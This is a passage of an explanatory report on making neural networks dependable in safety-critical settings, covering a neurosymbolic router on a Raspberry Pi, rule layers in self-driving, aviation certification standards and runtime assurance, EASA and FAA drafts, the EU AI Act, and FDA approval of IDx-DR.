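*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) tested this on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to three exact solvers, and only word problems to Phi-4-mini, a small language model. To recognise the type of question, it replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 categories, so "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes "command, number, operator, number". Four small automata, learned from 40 labelled questions and the language model's judgements, then check which type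 the sequence fits. This takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

The test had 25 questions of each type. The router ran with two limits on how many tokens the language model could write for a word problem. Program-of-Thought, the strongest competing method, has the same model write a short Python program for every question. The tool-calling agent lets the model choose among the router's solvers.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | Overall | Energy per question |
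|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, 512 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% | 141.3 mWh |
| Router, 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% | 33.1 mWh |
| Program-of-Thought | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% | 94.7 mWh |
| Tool-calling agent | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% | 75.0 mWh |

The router could be much more accurate than Program-of-Thought or use much less energy, but not both. At 98.3 percent accuracy, it used about 49 percent more energy. The advertised 2.8-fold energy saving comes from the version that scored 78.0 percent and failed most word problems. Word problems also took more than two minutes each at the higher limit.

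Logic questions account for about 21 of the 26 percentage points between the router's 98.3 and Program-of-Thought's 72.0. Program-of-Thought had to express these questions in Python, while the router used an engine written for that benchmark's sentence style. The comparison with the tool-calling agent is more informative because the agent had the same solvers as the router. The agent often failed to call the logic engine, and it wrote malformed calls to the algebra solver. Choosing the solver before the model runs avoids both errors.

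The router sent all 100 questions to the right place, but so did a set of hand-written patterns, which suggests that the four question types were easy to tell apart. By the 3/T rule, 100 correct choices support only the claim that the misrouting rate is below about 3 percent. A misrouted question may get an exact answer to the wrong problem. The result is encouraging for calculators and tutoring software on small devices but provides no evidence about cars.

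Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) found that neurosymbolic networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones on a less structured task, identifying aircraft in images. In the neurosymbolic version, described in *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025), a network predicts attributes of the aircraft, and a program works out the type from them. The training method, ISED, samples possible attributes, runs the program on them, and uses the results to estimate how to adjust the network.

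On one set of images, the neurosymbolic models scored 89.7 percent and the comparison models scored 92.1 percent. On the other set, the scores were 91.1 and 92.5 percent. The neurosymbolic models made about 30 percent more errors on the first set and 19 percent more on the second, but an analyst can trace a wrong identification to the attribute that caused it. A language-based tool reduced the manual work by generating the links between attributes and aircraft types from written descriptions.

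These tests measured classification accuracy on two collections of aircraft images, so they don't show whether the explanations help people make fewer mistakes. If training uses only the aircraft's type as the label, the model can also learn unintended meanings for the attributes, as in the addition tasks with handwritten digits.

In another PNNL study, *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) found that neurosymbolic models were more dependable than ordinary networks when a task involved defined arithmetic and complex inputs. The promised reduction in training data usually appeared only when some classes had far fewer examples than others. Some models also learned shortcuts that left them more vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs, even though they were as accurate as ordinary networks.

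### Do better networks make rule layers unnecessary?

An end-to-end driving system learns to turn camera images into steering and braking, with few or no hand-written rules in between. This saves much of the work described above. Tesla's 2024 release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software describe a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. That is good evidence about engineering effort, but not that the car can drive safely alone, and Tesla still required a driver to supervise it.

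Hand-designed structure can also cause failures. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software disregarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier movement whenever it reclassified her. A network trained to map images directly to actions wouldn't need to classify her, although it could still learn to ignore her movement.

A network that learns from human drivers also picks up habits that nobody has written down. Manas and colleagues describe an automated car that never edges forward at a four-way stop and so might wait forever, because human drivers expect some assertiveness. But a network can also learn to speed and roll through stop signs, as people do. A developer who wants to ban right turns on red can edit one rule in a rule layer, while changing a network's behaviour usually means retraining and retesting it.

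Testing a model on the rules is a weak substitute for enforcing them. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark on combinations of traffic rules, includes a question in which the driver must infer from sirens and flashing lights that an ambulance needs to pass. A correct answer is evidence that the model can identify the right action, but a car controlled by that model might still fail to pull over.

Waymo's recent school bus incidents don't clearly favour either design. The law is short and explicit, yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the software fix, so making a car obey a rule takes more than writing the rule correctly.

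Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should combine networks with symbolic software when people can specify the hard constraints, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. In their certified checking design, a network proposes an answer and a checker tests it. If the answer fails, the network tries again with a description of the error. After a set number of failures, an exact solver takes over. Every output has then passed a check or come from a sound solver, however bad the network is.

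On Sudoku, a network called SATNet solved 98.3 percent of puzzles like those in its training data, but only 3.2 percent when the puzzles gave fewer starting digits. A stronger network, AKOrN, solved 89.5 percent of the harder puzzles after generating thousands of candidate solutions for each. A system that used a network only to read the digits and a solver to complete the puzzle always satisfied the rules for the digits it had read.

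Sudoku is an unusually favourable case because an exact solver finishes the hardest puzzles in about 42 microseconds, while the network takes around 10 milliseconds, so there is no reason to let the network propose solutions. Delivery routing is closer to a real division of labour between proposing and checking. On routes with 100 stops and fixed time windows, learned methods that check and refine their routes reduced the share of infeasible ones from 38.22 to 0.03 percent.

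Kong and colleagues' predictions about networks are less convincing than their case for checking. They cite GPT-5's score of 33 percent on a set of hard Sudoku variants, but that model dates from 2025. They also cite a proof that any network approximating a computable function must fail on some inputs. This is too strong as a general claim, because the two-unit network in the section on verification, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), gives the absolute value of every number exactly.

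They say a purely neural system would refute their position if it broke the rules in fewer than 1 percent of cases on an unfamiliar test set agreed in advance. Future networks may well manage that, but a violation rate near 1 percent would still be far too high for a car that makes several decisions a second. Better networks make violations rarer, but they don't guarantee that any particular decision follows the rules.

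Mathematics suits this approach because its specifications are exact. A proof checker such as Lean's can confirm that each step of a proof follows, even if nobody understands how the network found the proof. Kong and colleagues report that one prover solved about 53 percent of a benchmark in a single attempt, while another, which searched for proofs with Lean checking every step, solved 95.08 percent. Different models and more searching may explain much of the gap. A stronger network still makes the checker more useful here because it finds more proofs worth checking.

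Most physical tasks only partly meet the three conditions. In driving, violations have serious consequences, and a program can easily check a speed or a gap. But it can't check "drive considerately" in the same way, and no exact solver can take over when the network has no acceptable plan. Kong and colleagues argue that certifying some constraints is always better than certifying none, but that is true only if the constraints are right and the fallback is safe. For example, a certified ban on crossing solid lines would stop a car from swerving around a fallen cyclist.

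A system can combine the two approaches to handle the broken-down car. A network trained on human driving could assess whether the car ahead has broken down and how long it is reasonable to wait. The rule layer would then check only whether the opposite lane is clear for long enough. If the manoeuvre takes 8 seconds and oncoming traffic travels at up to 20 m/s, there must be no oncoming vehicle within 160 metres of the point where the car returns to its lane. If the network mistakes a queue of traffic for a breakdown, the car will overtake rudely and illegally, but the check will still stop it pulling out in front of any oncoming vehicle that its sensors can detect.

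## What evidence do certification bodies accept?

Certification bodies usually ask for evidence that a neural network performs well enough under stated conditions, and rarely for proof that it is safe. Some also accept a verified safeguard around an unverified network. In aviation, most of the rules written specifically for learned components are still drafts.

### Why aviation's software rules fit networks badly

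DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Developers break each requirement down into more detailed ones, write code for those, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. Code that no test reached suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for.

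An engineer can easily trace a limit on an engine's shaft speed to a comparison in the code. In an ACAS Xu network, however, no single parameter implements the rule about an aircraft directly ahead, because all 13,000 parameters contribute to every advisory. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such functions as inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements.

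Coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. For example, the two-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) must not output more than 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Its program is a short loop that multiplies the input by each unit's weight, replaces a negative result with zero and adds up the results. A single test with x = 1 runs every line. It also takes both branches of the check for negative results, because one unit's result is positive and the other's is negative. The test therefore satisfies even the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, which is required for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

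Suppose training had produced a second weight of −2 instead of −1. The test at x = 1 still passes, and coverage is still complete. But at x = −1 the output is 2, which breaks the rule. The fault is in a weight, so measuring which lines ran can't show that the tests missed it.

EUROCAE, a European aviation standards organisation, hosts a working group on AI whose web page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". A greater difficulty for certification is that a neural network's parameters don't trace to individual requirements, even when its output is perfectly repeatable.

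### Leaving the network unassured

One way around the problem is to certify everything except the network. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which succeeded F3269-17, applies runtime assurance to drones. Its committee expects parts of it to suit crewed aircraft too.

The standard calls the unverified part the complex function. This can be a neural network, a nondeterministic algorithm or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. In the standard's example of ground-collision avoidance, the complex function is the pilot, because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

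The four parts around the complex function must all be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously. A safety assessment determines how much evidence is enough, based on the harm the complex function could cause.

| Part | What the designer must ensure |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks all data for consistency, filters data from unassured sources, and reports the accuracy and delay of what it passes on |
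| Safety monitor | Continuously checks behaviour, detects when the aircraft is about to leave its safe state, and selects exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Obeys only the monitor, and always passes on commands from exactly one source |
| Recovery function | Uses only assured data, has a command ready when the monitor selects it, and keeps the aircraft within its limits |

The designer has to define two boundaries. The outer one is the limit of acceptable behaviour, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner one triggers the recovery function. For the car that needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, a delay of 0.3 seconds for sensing, deciding and switching adds 6 metres. If the car must also stay 1 metre from the wall, the inner boundary must be at least 32 metres from the wall. The standard requires designers to add up all these delays, from the sensor reading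 to the end of the recovery.

They must also calculate where the protection works. For each recovery function, they find the conditions in which they can show that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor, they find the conditions in which it reliably detects trouble. The system is covered only where at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work:

coverage = (all recovery functions' conditions) ∩ (all monitors' conditions)

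For example, suppose a drone can land on the spot over flat ground or fly home in winds below 10 m/s, and its monitor works only below 100 metres. The drone is covered only when it is below 100 metres and either the ground is flat or the wind is below 10 m/s. The designer must ensure that nobody relies on the system outside those conditions.

Some important points are recommendations rather than requirements. Designers "should" choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid using the safeguard to make up for a badly designed complex function.

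One of the optional appendices applies this layout to a machine-learning autopilot. Its table of contents includes assured and unassured data, an input manager, several safety monitors, a recovery function and a switch, so the learned autopilot has the pilot's role from the ground-collision example. Another appendix covers a neural network that adjusts an unmanned aircraft's flight controls.

The arrangement is commercially attractive because a company can update the network after certification with fewer changes to the approval. But following the standard doesn't guarantee approval. When the committee wrote the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

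### Does the network still need evidence of its own?

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, NASA researchers Brat and Pai (2023) compared their preliminary recommendations with F3269-21 and found that the two mostly agree. The main difference is that Brat and Pai would still hold the primary system to its ordinary assurance obligations even when it has a monitor.

The network's reliability still affects safety when a monitor and recovery function back it up, because these safeguards run on hardware and sensors that can break. Suppose the safeguards together fail once in every 100,000 times the aircraft needs them. If the network needs rescuing every 10 hours, the aircraft will fail about once in a million hours. Meeting the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours would require a network that needs rescuing only once in 10,000 hours.

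Brat and Pai also want evidence of how a safeguard could cause a failure or fail along with the network. Anything that disables the network must not also disable the monitor, and engineers must include the monitor's faults in the safety analysis. The recovery function must work from any state in which the monitor might activate it. Safety rules should be precise and, where possible, written in formal logic.

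A higher false-alarm rate may be tolerable when the danger is more serious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needed a stricter limit on false alarms because pilots could switch it off. A neural network can't switch off its monitor, so a designer can set the monitor to intervene more readily, although the aircraft then does less useful flying.

### Europe's draft rules for learned components

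The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to define what evidence developers should provide about the learned part itself. It calls this learning assurance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), blogger mefby's summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance, explains that the evidence shifts from code to data. Developers have to show that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model also works in situations that were not in those data.

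They also describe the exact conditions the system can handle, such as the weather, runway types and lighting for a landing camera. EASA treats this description as a substitute for tracing. An investigator may not be able to link an output to a requirement, but can check whether the output occurred within the declared conditions. Nobody can check every possible input, so the draft's aim is to limit the remaining uncertainty.

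The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. The evidence required depends on this level and on the possible harm. EASA (2026) gave conference delegates from Asian and Pacific aviation authorities a list of questions that regulators could ask applicants. These include how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether tests covered abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment.

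None of this is in force yet:

- **The first proposed rules**, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. They set general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.
- **A second proposal** will adapt those standards to individual areas of aviation.
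- **The latest guidance** is also a draft. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until August 12. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

A trade blog post, *Christmas Challenge*, reports that the first proposal excludes systems that keep learning in service and those whose failure could be catastrophic. If the final rules keep the second exclusion, they won't cover a network with sole control of an airliner, but they could still cover one that advises a pilot.

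According to mefby, EASA distinguishes a conventional program, in which people wrote every rule into the code, from a reasoning engine that draws its own conclusions from a store of knowledge. A hand-written check on braking distance would therefore be ordinary software, which DO-178C suits well. A neurosymbolic system that reasons over hundreds of traffic rules could need a new kind of evidence, showing that its knowledge is correct and complete. This is another reason a small rule layer is easier to certify.

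EASA also leaves developers to work out how to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods to use.

### The joint standard and the FAA

Industry hopes to fill that gap with a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and the engineering organisation SAE International set up a joint committee to develop it in 2019. Slides from August 2025 listed a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed the standard as still in development, and the working group's page shows it as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026.

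The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach to AI in a nonbinding 2024 roadmap. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A fixed model is much easier to assess because the version in the aircraft is the one engineers tested. The FAA prefers to start with lower-risk uses and build on existing aviation safety rules.

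*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the FAA and EASA are holding regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation.

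### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, keep logs, and allow effective human oversight. A perfectly repeatable network could still fail to meet these requirements. The Act does not require determinism, and its definition of AI allows for systems that adapt after deployment.

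The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives these dates after an amendment earlier in the year:

- **December 2, 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in road-traffic management and electricity supply.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

One reason for the delay is that the supporting technical standards are late. Companies that follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

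These duties apply to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends EU aviation law so that future aviation rules take the duties into account, and EASA responded with NPA 2025-07. The Act treats cars similarly, through vehicle-safety law.

### Roads and medicine

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in safety-related systems in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. It builds on two older standards, one for faults in a car's electronics and one for hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera's inability to see through glare. Manufacturers turn the car's safety goals into requirements for the AI, show that the data and tests are adequate, and keep checking performance after sale.

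The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses updates more directly, by letting a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

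Suppose a network detects eye disease in photographs from one type of camera, and its maker wants it to work with a second type. The plan might allow the updated version into clinics only if it reaches at least 85 percent sensitivity on 1,000 new images that the developers never used in training. A new use, such as detecting a different disease, would generally need a separate application. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start.

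| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Behaviour of the learned part | Monitoring in service | Changes after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published | May be nondeterministic | Automatic, with a recovery function | Updates to the network are possible with less recertification |
| EASA's proposals | Draft | Must perform reliably in declared conditions | For declining performance and changing data | First proposal reportedly excludes learning in service |
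| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Must meet safety requirements for the AI | Checks on performance in the field | Manufacturer reassesses safety |
| FDA change control plans | In use | Must meet the plan's performance criteria | As the plan specifies | Allowed within the authorised plan |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Must be accurate and robust | Logs and checks after sale | Planned changes can avoid a new assessment |

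### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It lets engineers combine proofs, tests and operating limits, none of which would be enough alone.

A hypothetical driverless shuttle on a factory site travels at up to 5 m/s, responds within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², so it can stop within about 5.6 metres. Its safety case might contain four claims.

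| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The rule layer brakes fully whenever the detector reports a person within 6 metres ahead | Proof for every possible input |
| The shuttle can stop within 6 metres | Brake tests on wet and dry ground |
| The detector recognises people within 6 metres | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss |
| The shuttle never exceeds 5 m/s or runs in snow | Speed limiter and weather sensor |

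With 95 percent confidence, 3,000 trials without a miss show that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. If someone walks into the shuttle's path once every 100 hours, the shuttle will fail to brake for a person less than once in 100,000 hours. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how badly a shuttle at that speed could hurt someone.

The operating limit makes the other evidence sufficient. At 10 m/s the shuttle would need 17.5 metres to stop, so the tests at 6 metres would no longer support the argument, although the proof about the rule layer would still be valid. An assessor would also ask whether actors in staged encounters behave like tired workers on a night shift. The case doesn't cover someone who steps out 2 metres ahead, so the operator might need barriers at blind corners.

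Brat and Pai recommend this kind of argument for monitors, and suggest that software should check parts of the argument during operation where possible. The shuttle's weather sensor does this by testing the assumption that there is no snow.

### A learned system with approval

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a learned system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It gives a result without a specialist interpreting the images, so a family doctor's clinic can use it.

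The FDA based its authorisation on a clinical study of 900 patients at ten clinics. The software correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 percent of those without it. The FDA restricted the software to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the disease. It did not require a proof about the network's behaviour on every possible image.

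An error rate of about one in eight would be unacceptable in a system that keeps aircraft apart. Missing that share of patients was acceptable here because the disease usually develops slowly, patients with a negative result are told to return in a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. Because the permitted error rate was so high, 900 patients were enough to measure it.

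Aviation has moved more slowly. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said that the agency's framework would allow it to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work lists draft rules, guidance and research projects, but no certified system.
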